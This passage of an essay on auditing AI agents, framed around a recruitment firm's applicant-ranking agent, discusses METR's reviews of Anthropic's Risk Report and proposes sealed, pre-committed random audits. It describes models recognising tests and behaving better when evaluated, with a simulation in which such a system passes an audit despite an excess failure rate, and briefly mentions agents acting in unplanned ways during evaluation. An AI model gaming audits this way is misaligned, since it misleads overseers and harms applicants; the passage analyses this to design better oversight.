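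Even detailed publications may be hard to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, which is much harder to measure than the rate of lost job applications. An authority could test a claim that an agent loses at most one application in 1,000.

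Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the limits of a developer's own evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

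The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. METR also had extensive internal data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a large developer's evidence leaves this much room for disagreement, an authority shouldn't put much trust in a small recruitment firm's unaided judgement of its own agent.

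Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This would undermine the bound of 0.1%, which assumes that the agent treats a mock application like a real one. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's true failure rate is 6%, above the permitted 5%, but it fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it passes a 400-case audit 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a system that can't tell tests from real use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents under evaluation in July 2026 that acted in other ways their developer hadn't planned.

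deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit. Before the first real case arrives, an independent auditor secretly chooses at random which cases to examine, and publishes an encrypted record of the choice so that nobody can change it later. The agent then handles all the cases, and the auditor judges the chosen ones afterwards. The agent can't behave better on the audited cases because nothing distinguishes them.

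A sealed audit needs real cases, so at least part of it must take place after the agent starts ranking real applicants. The firm could run a pilot in which recruiters make every decision without seeing the agent's ranking, and the auditor compares their decisions with the ranking afterwards. That would protect applicants from a bad ranking, though the firm would have to follow the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions, including informed consent. Applicants who refuse consent might differ from those who agree, in which case the measured failure rate would apply only to people willing to take part.
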